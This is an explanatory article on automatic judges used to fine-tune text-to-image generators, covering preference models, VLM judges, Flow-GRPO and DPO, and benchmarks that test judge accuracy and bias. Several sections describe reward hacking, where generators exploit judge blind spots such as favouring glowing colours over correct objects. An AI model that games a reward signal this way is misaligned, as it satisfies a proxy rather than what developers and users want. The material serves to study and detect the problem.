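# Poorly tested multimodal judges as a cause of misalignment in fine-tuned image generators

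## How an automatic judge trains an image generator

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images. Many then fine-tune it, which means training it further to make pictures that people like better or that follow the prompt more closely. Fine-tuning requires rating the pictures the generator makes during training, and human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. So developers use a second model, called an automatic judge, which takes a picture (usually with its prompt) and returns a score. The training procedure then adjusts the generator to raise that score.

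The result of fine-tuning depends heavily on which features of a picture affect the judge's score. If a judge gives a hand with six fingers the same score as a hand with five, nothing in the fine-tuning pushes the generator toward five. If it gives glaring colors a higher score, the generator's pictures will tend to become more glaring. Such errors are easy to miss before fine-tuning because a judge can agree with people about most pictures and still misjudge one kind of flaw.

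### From noise to a picture

Most current generators are diffusion models or flow-matching models, two closely related designs. In both, developers spoil real images with random noise and train the network to reverse the damage, as Lamba, Ravish and colleagues explain in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2026). In the flow-matching version the spoiled image is a simple mixture:

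$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is a real image, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $t$ runs from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the mixture $x_t$, the value of $t$ and the prompt, and learns to predict the velocity $\epsilon - x_0$, which points from the image toward the noise. To make a new image, the program starts with noise at $t = 1$ and takes a few dozen small steps against the predicted velocity until it reaches $t = 0$. Many diffusion models predict the noise instead of the velocity, and their samplers often add a little new noise at every step. Systems such as Stable Diffusion run this process on a compressed version of the image and decode the result at the end.

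The loss in this first round of training measures how well the network removes noise. It has no term for whether a prompt for three cats produced three cats. Lamba and colleagues list the resulting problems as miscounted objects, wrong colors, blurred or malformed pictures, and unrequested explicit content, which comes from images in the training data. Developers fine-tune the generator against a judge to try to correct these problems.

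### Three kinds of judge

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, divide existing judges into three groups. One consists mainly of small scoring models built on CLIP or BLIP, networks that relate images to text. PickScore and HPS (Human Preference Score) are versions of CLIP that their developers fine-tuned on records of which images people preferred. ImageReward does much the same with BLIP. The usual name for such a judge is a preference model. Its training data are pairs of images for the same prompt $c$, and in each pair a person has chosen one image, $x_w$, over the other, $x_l$. Training minimizes

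$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x_w, c) - r(x_l, c)\big)$$

where $r$ is the judge's score and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the score of the chosen image rises above the score of the other. Only the difference counts, so a score of 21 from a preference model means little until another image for the same prompt has a score to set beside it.

The LAION aesthetics predictor is a still simpler scoring model. It computes a linear function of CLIP's internal description of an image and does not use the prompt. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) used it as a training signal in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. Its developers fitted it to 176,000 human ratings on a scale from 1 to 10, and Black and colleagues note that the highest-rated images were mostly artwork.

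Vision-language models (VLMs), which are language models that also accept images, form another group. Some developers prompt an existing VLM, and others fine-tune one for judging. VQAScore gives the model a question about the image and uses the probability of a particular answer as the score, while UnifiedReward is a VLM fine-tuned to output scores directly. *ReasonGen-R1* (2025) describes an image generator whose developers asked an off-the-shelf model, Qwen-2.5-VL 7B, whether the picture was consistent with the prompt. Two years earlier, Black and colleagues had tried a less direct method. They had a VLM called LLaVA describe the picture, then measured how closely the description resembled the prompt. They point out that a detail of the prompt can count toward the score this way only if the VLM can recognize it in the picture.

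A VLM can also give graded scores. In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned VLMs to answer with a whole number from 1 to 5, then averaged the five numbers, weighting each by the probability the model assigned it. If the model assigns 10% to a 3, 60% to a 4 and 30% to a 5, the image gets 4.2.

Object detectors make up the remaining group. A detector such as Grounding DINO finds named objects in a picture and draws a box around each, and a fixed rule converts the boxes into a score. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, used the rule

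$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{found}} - N_{\text{asked}}|}{N_{\text{asked}}}$$

for prompts about counting. If the prompt asks for four giraffes and the detector finds three, the picture scores 0.75. For prompts about color or position, a correct count earns part of the score and the correct color or position earns the rest. The rule has no term for how a giraffe looks, so a giraffe with five legs scores as well as any other, provided that the detector still recognizes it.

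Any judge whose number serves as the training signal is a reward model, whichever group it belongs to.

### The objective

Most of the methods that fine-tune a generator against a reward model pursue some version of the same goal:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\; x \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\big[\,r(x, c)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the generator's weights, and $p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$ is the probability distribution over the pictures it produces from prompt $c$. The first term is the average score of those pictures. The second is the KL penalty, which discourages the generator from moving away from the base model, the generator before this training. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when both models produce the same pictures with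 the same probabilities, and it grows as their distributions become more different. The number $\beta$ sets how much the average score must rise to offset a given increase in the divergence.

In practice, developers apply the penalty at each denoising step. For flow models, Liu and colleagues show that it then reduces to a weighted squared difference between the velocities that the two networks predict, which takes little computation. They report that a well-tuned penalty protects picture quality and variety but makes training longer. The penalty is optional. Black and colleagues maximize the average score alone, which is equivalent to setting $\beta$ to zero.

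### How the score reaches the weights

The most direct way to train a generator with a judge is to differentiate the judge's score. If the judge is a neural network, a program can compute how the score changes with each pixel, and from that how it changes with each weight of the generator. ReFL, introduced with ImageReward, stops the denoising at a random step near the end, has the generator predict the clean image in one step, scores that prediction, and sends the gradient back through that one step. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, score the finished image instead. Their method, DRaFT, can send the gradient back through all 50 sampling steps, but gradients can explode over that many steps. Sending the gradient back through only the last few steps gave better results, and using just the last step also worked well.

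By passing gradients from the judge to the generator, Clark and colleagues raised scores on the LAION aesthetics predictor more than 200 times faster than Black and colleagues did with reinforcement learning. This method requires a differentiable judge, and a VLM that writes out its reasoning before it gives a score may not qualify. *Z-Reward* (2026) describes one solution, a judge trained to condense such reasoned verdicts into probabilities over possible scores, whose average is differentiable.

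Reinforcement learning makes no such demand on the judge. Black and colleagues treat the making of a picture as a series of decisions. At each step the generator has the prompt and a noisy image in front of it and draws a slightly cleaner image from a probability distribution; the score arrives only after the last step. Because the distribution at each step is a simple bell curve, the program can calculate exactly how probable the chosen step was. The method, DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), follows the gradient

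$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\right]$$

where $x_0$ is now the finished picture. In words: make every step on the way to a picture more probable, in proportion to the score the picture received. The judge can be anything that returns a number. One of Black and colleagues' test cases used the size of the compressed image file.

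Flow models needed an adaptation because their usual sampler has no randomness after the first draw of noise. The same starting noise and prompt always produce the same picture, which leaves nothing to explore. Liu and colleagues replaced the sampler with a random one that preserves the overall distribution of pictures at every noise level. They also found that pictures made during training need only 10 denoising steps, instead of the 40 that their generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, normally uses. Reducing the steps alone made training more than four times faster.

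Flow-GRPO takes its last four letters from group relative policy optimization, a method that came from language models. For each prompt the generator makes a group of $G$ pictures, and the judge's score for picture $i$ becomes an advantage, meaning its standing within the group:

$$\hat{A}^{\,i} = \frac{r(x^i, c) - \text{mean}\{r(x^1, c), \dots, r(x^G, c)\}}{\text{std}\{r(x^1, c), \dots, r(x^G, c)\}}$$

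A picture's advantage is positive if it scores above the group's average and negative if it scores below. Using a detector-based judge, Liu and colleagues raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score on GenEval, a test of counting, color and position, from 63% to 95%. The same detector-based procedure supplied both the training score and the test, so the result shows how effectively the method raises a chosen score but is weaker evidence about the pictures in general. *DanceGRPO* (2025), published the same month, extended the group-relative method to both diffusion and flow models. According to Hong and colleagues, its judges were HPS and CLIP. Such work has multiplied since the middle of 2025, according to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026).

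A more recent variant, *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), does not use step probabilities. It converts each picture's relative score into a number between 0 and 1, then uses the ordinary denoising loss to move the generator toward the better pictures and away from the worse ones. On GenEval, it reached 98% within 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 95%.

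A judge can also make all its comparisons before the generator's training begins, marking which of two pictures for the same prompt is better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then makes the generator more likely than the base model to produce the better picture and less likely to produce the other. The training uses no scores, but the judge's errors still affect it as wrong labels. If the pairs were fixed in advance, the generator cannot be rewarded for a new kind of picture it produces during training.

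Finally, some methods adjust the starting noise instead of fine-tuning the generator's weights. DOODL, as Clark and colleagues describe it, sends the judge's gradient back to the initial noise and shifts that noise until the resulting picture scores higher. ReNO (reward-based noise optimization) uses the same principle. The procedure has to start afresh for every prompt, which makes generation slow. A faulty judge can spoil the picture being optimized, but it does not change the generator.

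### One prompt, one training step

Suppose Flow-GRPO trains an image generator on the prompt "a woman playing tennis on a clay court". The generator makes images in groups of four, and the judge, a preference model, scores each image between 0 and 1. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Picture | Judge's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The woman has no racket | 0.57 | −1.00 |
| Correct, flat light | 0.59 | −0.33 |
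| Correct, slightly soft focus | 0.59 | −0.33 |
| Glowing orange court, racket bent in the middle | 0.65 | +1.67 |

The mean score is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.03, so the last picture, 0.05 above the mean, gets an advantage of 0.05 / 0.03, or about 1.67. The judge scored only the finished images, so all ten denoising steps that produced a picture share its advantage. The update makes all ten steps that led to the orange court more probable, including whichever steps bent the racket. It makes the steps that led to the other three pictures, two of which matched the prompt, less probable.

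Two mechanisms restrain the update. The first is a limit on how much one batch of pictures can change the generator. If the limit is 20%, then once a favored step has become 1.2 times as probable as it was when the pictures were made, making it more probable adds nothing to the training objective. The second is the KL penalty. It is zero at the first update because the generator still equals the base model. Several hundred updates later, the divergence at a step might be 2, and with $\beta$ at 0.04 the penalty would be 0.08. The procedure then moves to the next prompt, and later returns to the tennis prompt with a slightly different generator.

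The advantage formula discards the absolute level of the scores. The best of four pictures gets a positive advantage even if all four are bad, and a gap of 0.06, which may be small on this judge's scale, becomes two standard deviations. If all four pictures tie, the generator learns nothing from that prompt. For this reason, Xu and colleagues discard prompts in advance when the base model's pictures get scores that are too similar.

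### What counts as reward hacking

The developer's true objective is for the tennis generator to make pictures that match the prompt, look real and are safe to show. The proxy objective is whatever the judge's score actually rewards, which in the example includes an orange glow. Hong and colleagues define reward hacking as optimizing an imperfect proxy in a way that makes performance on the true objective worse. A single update like the one above does not meet this definition, but a thousand of them do if they raise the average score while more and more rackets come out bent. Liu and colleagues also count a loss of variety as reward hacking, when the score rises and the pictures all come to look alike.

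Misalignment is a broader term than reward hacking. A generator is misaligned when it reliably produces something other than what the true objective calls for, whatever the cause. The term does not imply that the generator intends anything. A base model can be misaligned because of the images in its training data, before any judge has scored it, and reward hacking is one way later training can make misalignment worse.

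The score rises whether or not reward hacking occurs, so detecting it requires a held-out measure, either a human rating or a second judge that was not used in training. Even a second judge may fail if it shares the first one's blind spot, a kind of flaw that does not affect the score. In the example, neither the glow nor the bent racket lowered the score. A held-out judge that penalized strong color but not bent rackets would detect the glow and miss the racket.

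### Judges behind released generators

Training on a judge's verdicts has become routine among developers who publish technical reports. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as crucial to reaching the best current quality. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) reports large-scale DPO, followed by a smaller final round of the group-relative method with a reward model. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) describes Flow-GRPO with the KL penalty and two judges, one for aesthetics and one for agreement with the prompt. *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) reports using DPO to reduce distorted structures, then a method related to Flow-GRPO with "proprietary reward models", which nobody outside the company can test. It is unknown how many of the developers who publish nothing also train on a judge's verdicts.

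Xu and colleagues trained Qwen-Image-2.0-RL using three fine-tuned VLMs as judges, one for agreement with the prompt, one for aesthetics and one for portraits. The prompt judge caps the score of any picture that gets the objects or their number wrong. The portrait judge checks for wrong finger counts and distorted faces, and was also trained on ratings of facial attractiveness. For each prompt, the program normalizes each judge's scores within the group of images, so that no judge dominates merely because its numbers are larger. It then adds the three scores using fixed weights that differ between portraits, landscapes, lettering and other categories.

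Even with purpose-built judges, Xu and colleagues ran into reward hacking. When they applied the training to all 40 denoising steps, the pictures deteriorated within a few iterations. They then trained on only some of the steps, mostly the early, noisy ones that determine a scene's layout, and report that this slowed the reward hacking.

They disclose less about the judges' own reliability. Their chapter on reward modeling compares a judge trained on absolute ratings with one trained on pairs by fine-tuning a generator with each and comparing the results. In the examples shown, the judge trained on absolute ratings led to better texture and fewer artifacts (visible structural faults, such as a duplicated limb). This is a sensible test because it examines a judge's effect in training. But it rests on a handful of pictures, and the human raters who supplied the two judges' training data had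 followed different instructions, so the format of the ratings may not explain the whole difference. The comparison also includes no figure for agreement with human raters. The finished generator did better on held-out measures. In an online arena where users vote between anonymous pairs of pictures, its rating rose from 1115 to 1193. Those votes are good evidence that people liked the pictures more overall, but they don't show which flaws the three judges had missed.

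*Z-Image* (2025) describes a more careful use of automatic judges. VLMs first labelled pairs for DPO only on matters with a clear right answer, such as spelling and the number of objects, and people checked and cleaned the labels. Training for aesthetics and realism came afterwards, using the group-relative method and a reward model that scores how well a picture follows the prompt, its aesthetic appeal and how artificial it looks. To train the prompt-following score, human raters clicked on each element of the prompt that a picture had failed to satisfy, and the share of satisfied elements became the target, which is a more exact record than a general preference. However, the account of the training gives no test results for the reward model.

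Seedream 3.0's developers replaced a CLIP judge with VLM judges of between 1 billion and more than 20 billion parameters, and *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) states that the larger ones modeled preferences better. *RewardDance* (2025), which uses Seedream 3.0 among its test cases, reports both the accuracy of judges of different sizes and the results they produced. When a judge was applied during image generation, the generator's score for agreement with the prompt rose steadily with the judge's size, from 74.1 without a judge to 80.5 with the largest. The judges' accuracy on their own test set did not rise steadily with size, most clearly among the models of 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters. *RewardDance* concludes that a judge's test set should resemble the prompts on which the generator will be evaluated and include pairs of varying difficulty.

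## How judges are tested, and whether the tests predict training results

Developers usually test a judge on pairs of images that people have already compared. Each pair comes with a prompt and a label for the better image, and the judge's pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which its choice matches the label. The test needs no training run and gives a single number for ranking judges. It is less clear how well that number predicts the generator's quality after training. In *RewardDance*, the two did not consistently rise together.

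### What a test can measure

A judge does not always have a preference. It may give both images the same score, or scores so close that the tester treats the pair as a tie. If a judge is right on $C$ pairs, wrong on $W$ and tied on $T$, then

$$\text{accuracy with ties} = \frac{C}{C+W+T} \qquad\qquad \text{accuracy without ties} = \frac{C}{C+W}$$

If a judge picks the better image in 40 of 100 pairs, picks the worse one in 10, and declares a tie in the other 50, its accuracy is 40% when ties count as errors and 80% when they are excluded. Guessing gives 50%, so a judge that scores below 50% with ties excluded tends to prefer the worse image. When ties count as errors, a score below 50% may only mean that the judge is often undecided.

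When a judge scores two pictures as tied, the generator learns nothing from the pair, but when the judge prefers the worse picture, training moves the generator toward it. Accuracy with ties excluded is therefore the better guide to harm, and the number of ties indicates how much of the training data would be wasted. Preference models rarely give two pictures exactly the same score, so the tester has to choose how close two scores must be to count as a tie. The group-relative methods have no such cutoff, so a difference that the tester ignored can still affect training.

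Some VLMs that look at both images at once favor whichever comes first, and others favor whichever comes second. Such a judge could get every pair right or every pair wrong depending on where the better image is placed, so a careful tester runs each pair in both orders. A VLM's preference may also depend on the rating scale. It should prefer the same image whether it answers with a number from 0 to 5, a number from 0 to 10 or a word such as "poor" or "good" (a Likert scale), but often it does not. VLMs also normally sample their answers at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between runs, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give.

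Tests of demographic bias instead use images that an unbiased judge would score equally. The tester takes a description, such as an occupation, that doesn't specify a person's appearance, and varies the apparent age, race or gender of the person in the picture.

### MJ-Bench

In *MJ-Bench*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) argued that developers often rely on judges without testing them adequately, "potentially leading to misalignment and unsafe fine-tuning outcomes". Their benchmark tests judges on alignment (here, whether the picture matches the prompt), safety, image quality and demographic bias. For alignment, safety and quality, each item consists of a prompt, a chosen image and a rejected image. The chosen image has to be better for a reason a person can check, and human experts validated the pairs.

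The alignment pairs come from three public datasets. A VLM, LLaVA-NeXT-34B, selected pairs in which one picture gets an object, attribute, action, position or count wrong, and people verified the selection. For safety, the team took prompts known to produce inappropriate pictures, had GPT-3.5 delete the one or two most toxic words, and generated a picture from each version of the prompt. They made more safety pairs by painting suitable objects over the offending areas of not-safe-for-work images. For quality, they used a detector to find hands, faces, limbs and torsos, and another model to distort one of these regions. Other rejected images are out of focus or have motion blur. The team introduced all these quality faults deliberately, and a generator under training may well produce different ones.

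The bias test covers 80 occupations and 60 fields of study. Chen and colleagues edited images to vary the person's age, race and gender, and for occupations also nationality and religion. The judge sees each version separately and rates how likely the person is to do that job or study that subject. One measure, ACC, is the share of pairs of versions whose scores differ by less than a set threshold. The other two depend on the whole set of scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

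$$\text{GES} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |s_i - s_j|}{2n^2\mu} \qquad\qquad \text{NDS} = 1 - \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

GES is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, and NDS is 1 minus the relative spread. Both equal 1 when all versions get the same score.

A judge that gives every picture the same score is perfectly fair by all three of these measures, but useless. LLaVA-1.5-7B had the highest ACC of the 21 judges, 83.7%, but its accuracy without ties was between 50% and 52% on alignment, safety and quality. GES and NDS also depend on where a judge's scale begins. Scores of 3 and 5 give a GES of 0.88 and an NDS of 0.75. Adding 20 to both scores raises these to 0.98 and 0.96, although adding a constant to every score doesn't affect group-relative training or which image is chosen as better for DPO.

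Safety results depend heavily on how ties are treated. Among the pairs on which each judge had a preference, GPT-4o chose the safer image in 100%, PickScore in 42.2% and HPS-v2.1 in 41.3%. When ties count as errors, the figures fall to 35.3% for GPT-4o, 37.2% for PickScore and 18.8% for HPS-v2.1. A developer who compared GPT-4o and PickScore only on this second measure would have wrongly chosen PickScore. If both averages cover the same pairs, PickScore preferred the less safe image in about half of all pairs, and GPT-4o in none.

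This arithmetic is approximate. Four entries in the published table have higher accuracy with ties than without, which cannot happen if both averages use the same pairs and weights. Claude 3 Opus, for example, scores 57.1% on alignment with ties and 55.9% without. Perhaps the averages weight the subcategories differently.

Judges that did badly on safety could do very well on other criteria. With ties excluded, HPS-v2.1 had the highest alignment accuracy of all 21 judges, 70.1%, and it recognized 93.5% of the planted quality faults on which it had a preference. Chen and colleagues conclude that small scoring models give better feedback than open VLMs on alignment and quality, but worse feedback on safety and bias. GPT-4o had the best average score.

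Image order had a large effect on the open VLMs of the time. InternVL-Chat 1.5 was right on 75.8% of alignment pairs when the better image came first and on 34.8% when it came second. Qwen-VL-Chat had the opposite tendency, with 31.1% and 73.0%. Their overall accuracies with ties, 55.3% and 52.1%, are the averages of these figures, so they don't show that position decided many of the verdicts. InternVL's alignment accuracy also depended on the rating scale. It was 27.6% on a scale from 0 to 5, 75.8% from 0 to 10 and 35.3% from 0 to 100. GPT-4o's accuracy varied less, between 56% and 64% across all six scales tested.

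The later conference version of *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2025) adds composition and visualization as perspectives. It repeats the warning about unsafe fine-tuning. GPT-4o still has the best average score.

### Six judges, six generators

Chen and colleagues also trained generators, because a benchmark of pairs can't by itself show how a judge's feedback affects fine-tuning. They used DPO to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 separately on feedback from six of the judges that had done best on average. Human raters then ranked the six generators' pictures from 1 (best) to 6, using 100 prompts for each perspective tested. The table shows each judge's accuracy and the average rank of the generator trained on its feedback.

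| Judge | Alignment accuracy without / with ties | Generator's rank, alignment | Safety accuracy without / with ties | Generator's rank, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.5 / 61.5 | 2.50 | 100.0 / 35.3 | 1.89 |
| GPT-4 Vision | 67.0 / 66.1 | 2.68 | 97.6 / 26.5 | 1.94 |
| Gemini Ultra | 69.0 / 67.2 | 2.54 | 95.1 / 13.1 | 1.64 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 55.9 / 57.1 | 2.62 | 78.9 / 13.4 | 2.10 |
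| InternVL-Chat 1.5 | 67.6 / 55.3 | 3.05 | 60.0 / 6.3 | 2.35 |
| HPS-v2.1 | 70.1 / 47.3 | 2.35 | 41.3 / 18.8 | 2.39 |

Chen and colleagues say that the human rankings differ slightly from the benchmark but that the overall trend largely agrees. Spearman's rank correlation is one way to check this. It compares two orderings of the same $n$ items,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between an item's two positions. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. For safety without ties, the squared differences add up to 6, so $\rho$ is 0.83. For alignment without ties they add up to 24, which gives 0.31. With ties counted as errors, the alignment figure is −0.14 and the safety figure 0.20. These coefficients are arithmetic on the published tables and do not appear in the paper.

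So the claimed agreement holds fairly well for safety and poorly for alignment. But with only six judges, a random ordering would reach 0.83 or more about 3% of the time and 0.31 or more about 28% of the time. The alignment result also depends on a single judge. The generator fine-tuned with HPS-v2.1 ranked best on alignment and had the most first places. Without that judge, the correlation falls from 0.31 to −0.20 when ties are left out, but rises from −0.14 to 0.50 when ties count as errors. For bias, the same calculation gives 0.14 with ACC, 0.54 with GES and 0.83 with NDS.

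HPS-v2.1 probably scores low with ties because of the margin within which two scores count as a tie. It often gives two images similar scores, and Chen and colleagues report that its accuracy drops sharply as they widen the margin. DPO uses only the ranking of the two images, so the narrow gaps did not necessarily hurt the generator.

On safety, HPS-v2.1, the judge with below-chance accuracy, produced the worst-ranked generator, as the warning about untested judges would predict. But that generator's average rank of 2.39 was barely worse than the 2.35 of InternVL's generator, and raters compared the six fine-tuned generators only with each other, not with the base model. The experiment therefore indicates that better safety judges lead to safer generators, but it doesn't show whether training on HPS-v2.1 made Stable Diffusion 1.5 less safe than before.

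In a smaller comparison, Chen and colleagues trained generators on feedback from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Vision and Claude 3 Opus, using both DPO and DDPO, the reinforcement learning method of Black and colleagues. The generators trained on GPT-4o's feedback had similar average ranks with DPO (2.20) and DDPO (2.28). With feedback from Claude, which had the lowest alignment accuracy of the three judges, the average rank worsened from 3.00 with DPO to 5.17 with DDPO. A less accurate judge may therefore do more damage in reinforcement learning, where it keeps scoring new pictures as the generator changes, than in DPO, though one small comparison is weak evidence for this.

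### Harder pairs and newer judges

Generators have improved a great deal since Stable Diffusion 1.5, and choosing the better of two good pictures is harder than spotting a missing object. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks, including text-to-image generation, with pictures from recent systems such as GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Three professional annotators compared each pair without knowing which generator had made which image. After the team removed pairs on which the annotators disagreed or had no clear preference, agreement on the remaining text-to-image pairs was 95.3%. Each judge evaluates every pair in both orders, and both verdicts count, so a judge that always favors the first image scores 50%.

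The best judge on text-to-image pairs was Gemini 3 Pro, at 74.4%. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both reached 70.5%, the open model Qwen3-VL-32B reached 64.1%, and GPT-4o, the best judge in MJ-Bench on average, reached 60.3%. The preference models that developers have used most for fine-tuning did worse, with PickScore at 58.6%, HPSv2 at 54.7% and ImageReward at 54.0%. Hu and colleagues suggest that these models learned from images made by older generators and have trouble with images from newer ones. HPSv3, a later VLM-based version of HPS, reached 60.2%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which *ReasonGen-R1* used off the shelf as its judge, scored 50.4%, about as well as guessing.

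The figures are low partly because of how Hu and colleagues chose the pairs. Before any person saw the pairs, nine VLM judges compared each one in both orders, and the team discarded any pair on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. They regard such pairs as nearly trivial, and most probably were. But without human labels, the filter also removed any pair on which almost all the judges made the same mistake. If current VLMs miss the same flaw, such as a certain kind of bent racket, the benchmark may lack the pairs that would have exposed this weakness.

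Accuracy on pairs of pictures from the same generator is more relevant to fine-tuning than overall accuracy, because training with a group-relative method always compares such pairs. Judges are less accurate on them. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 79.7% of pairs from two different generators and 70.4% of pairs from the same one. The figures were 75.6% and 66.8% for GPT-5, and 71.0% and 59.1% for Qwen3-VL-32B. Overall accuracy therefore overstates how reliable a judge would be in training.

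Smaller judges have since come close to the large commercial models on this benchmark. *RationalRewards* (2026) reports that its judge, which has 8 billion parameters, approaches GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter judge to write weighted criteria for each prompt before scoring, and it reached 72.0% on the text-to-image pairs. Small size matters in practice because a judge has to score very large numbers of pictures during reinforcement learning. Neither result covers safety or demographic bias, which Hu and colleagues left for future extensions of the benchmark.

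### Scoring one picture or comparing several

Much of the recent work on testing judges concerns image editing, in which the generator receives a picture and an instruction for changing it. The judge has to check that the change was made and that the rest of the picture stayed the same. Two benchmarks for this task, published independently in 2025, are both called EditReward-Bench. *EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) built its version from 3,072 pairs, with two experts discussing each set of edited pictures until they agreed on a ranking. *EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used 500 groups of pictures and also asked judges to order three or four pictures at once, giving credit only if every pair within the group was ordered correctly. Scores on the two benchmarks differ so much that an accuracy on "EditReward-Bench" is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.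 GPT-5 scored 75.5% for overall quality on the *EditScore* benchmark and 37.8% on the *EditReward* benchmark, while the 9-billion-parameter editing judge of Kan and colleagues scored 85.6% and 46.4%.

Wu and colleagues also measured how consistently their human experts rated the same edits. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.67 for following the instruction and 0.60 for visual quality. The experts agreed less about whether an image looked good than about whether it followed the instruction, so their ratings are a less reliable standard for measuring a judge's accuracy on visual quality.

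The way a judge is asked to compare images can matter as much as the choice of judge. In *GenArena*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared pointwise scoring, where a VLM rates each picture alone, with pairwise comparison, where it sees both. With no further training, switching to pairwise comparison took Qwen3-VL-8B from 49.1% to 60.5% on text-to-image pairs and from 58.3% to 83.7% on Luo and colleagues' editing pairs. Agreement between repeated runs on the editing pairs also improved, from an alpha of 0.58 to 0.71.

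Part of this gain may come from ties. Luo and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the better picture has the higher score, so a VLM that gives both pictures an 8 is marked wrong. A forced choice removes that kind of error. Ties could also explain why Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 43.2% for overall quality on the same pairs, below chance, even if it doesn't tend to prefer bad edits. Averaging several runs also helps, perhaps because averages rarely tie. The accuracy of EditScore-7B, a judge that Luo and colleagues trained for editing, rose from 65.9% to 72.7% when they averaged four scores. In Multimodal RewardBench 2, where the judge compares two pictures directly, a majority vote over nine runs added at most about one percentage point.

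Li and colleagues then used pairwise verdicts to rank image editors. They converted wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and compared the ranking with LMArena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes between anonymous pictures. The rank correlation was 0.86, against 0.36 for pointwise scores on the same set of prompts. However, most of the pointwise scores came from other developers' publications, so more than the question format varied. For tasks that combine several source pictures, the correlation between the pairwise ranking and LMArena fell to 0.50. Ranking finished editors is also easier than judging single pictures, because errors in individual verdicts can cancel out over thousands of comparisons.

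Side-by-side comparison does not always help. In *EditAgent*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same large gain on Luo and colleagues' pairs: Qwen3.8-27B went from 72.1% when it scored pictures one at a time to 85.9% when it saw all the candidates together. They also built a test with 600 sets of edits, covering 30 types, in which five professional retouchers marked every usable result. On this test, seeing the candidates together raised the judge's success at picking a usable edit only from 71.6% to 73.6%. Success fell from 54.2% to 47.2% for edits to light and color, and from 65.0% to 36.8% for enhancement. Correct edits of these types change the picture only slightly.

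The EditAgent judge did better when Xu and colleagues gave it a record for each candidate, with a map of the changed areas, close-ups, and measurements of color and geometry. Success rose to 81.3% overall and 80.3% for enhancement. Without the records, no individual judge they compared was the most accurate on every group of edits. A crude measure of similarity to the source picture beat all the others on light, color and enhancement but did no better than chance on changes of style and geometry. An average over edit types is therefore a poor guide to how a judge would perform in training on any one type.

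Pairwise comparisons can also replace single scores as the training signal. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a judge compares pictures that the generator FLUX.1-dev made for the same prompt. The overall score of the generator trained this way was 5.84% higher than that of the strongest version trained on single scores. The comparisons came from UnifiedReward-Think and the single scores from UnifiedReward, so the gain may be partly due to the different judge.

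### From accuracy to training results

The simplest use of a judge is selection, in which the generator makes several pictures and the judge picks one. A judge's accuracy predicts fairly well how good its picks will be. Hu and colleagues had seven VLM judges choose the best of eight outputs on each of four tasks and found a correlation above 0.8 between the judges' accuracy and the quality of what they chose. With GPT-5 choosing, the generator FLUX's score on a text-to-image test rose from 73% to 79%. But selection leaves the generator unchanged, so a judge that overrates glowing orange courts can pick one only if the generator happened to make it, whereas in fine-tuning the generator can learn to make more of them.

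Judges can also select training data. Wu and colleagues used their judge to pick 20,000 examples from a larger, noisy dataset and fine-tuned the editor Step1X-Edit on them. The editor scored 7.1 out of 10, compared with 6.7 after training on the full dataset. This comparison doesn't test whether a more accurate judge would have raised the score further.

Finding out whether the tests predict training results requires training the same generator with different judges and keeping everything else the same. Luo and colleagues did this using Flow-GRPO and the editor OmniGen2. The table gives each judge's accuracy for overall quality on their pairs and the editor's score on GEdit-Bench, an editing test in which a VLM rates the results.

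| Judge used in training | Judge's accuracy | Editor's score |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 6.28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.2% | 6.22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1% | 6.42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.5% | 6.73 |
| EditScore-7B, average of four scores | 72.7% | 6.68 |

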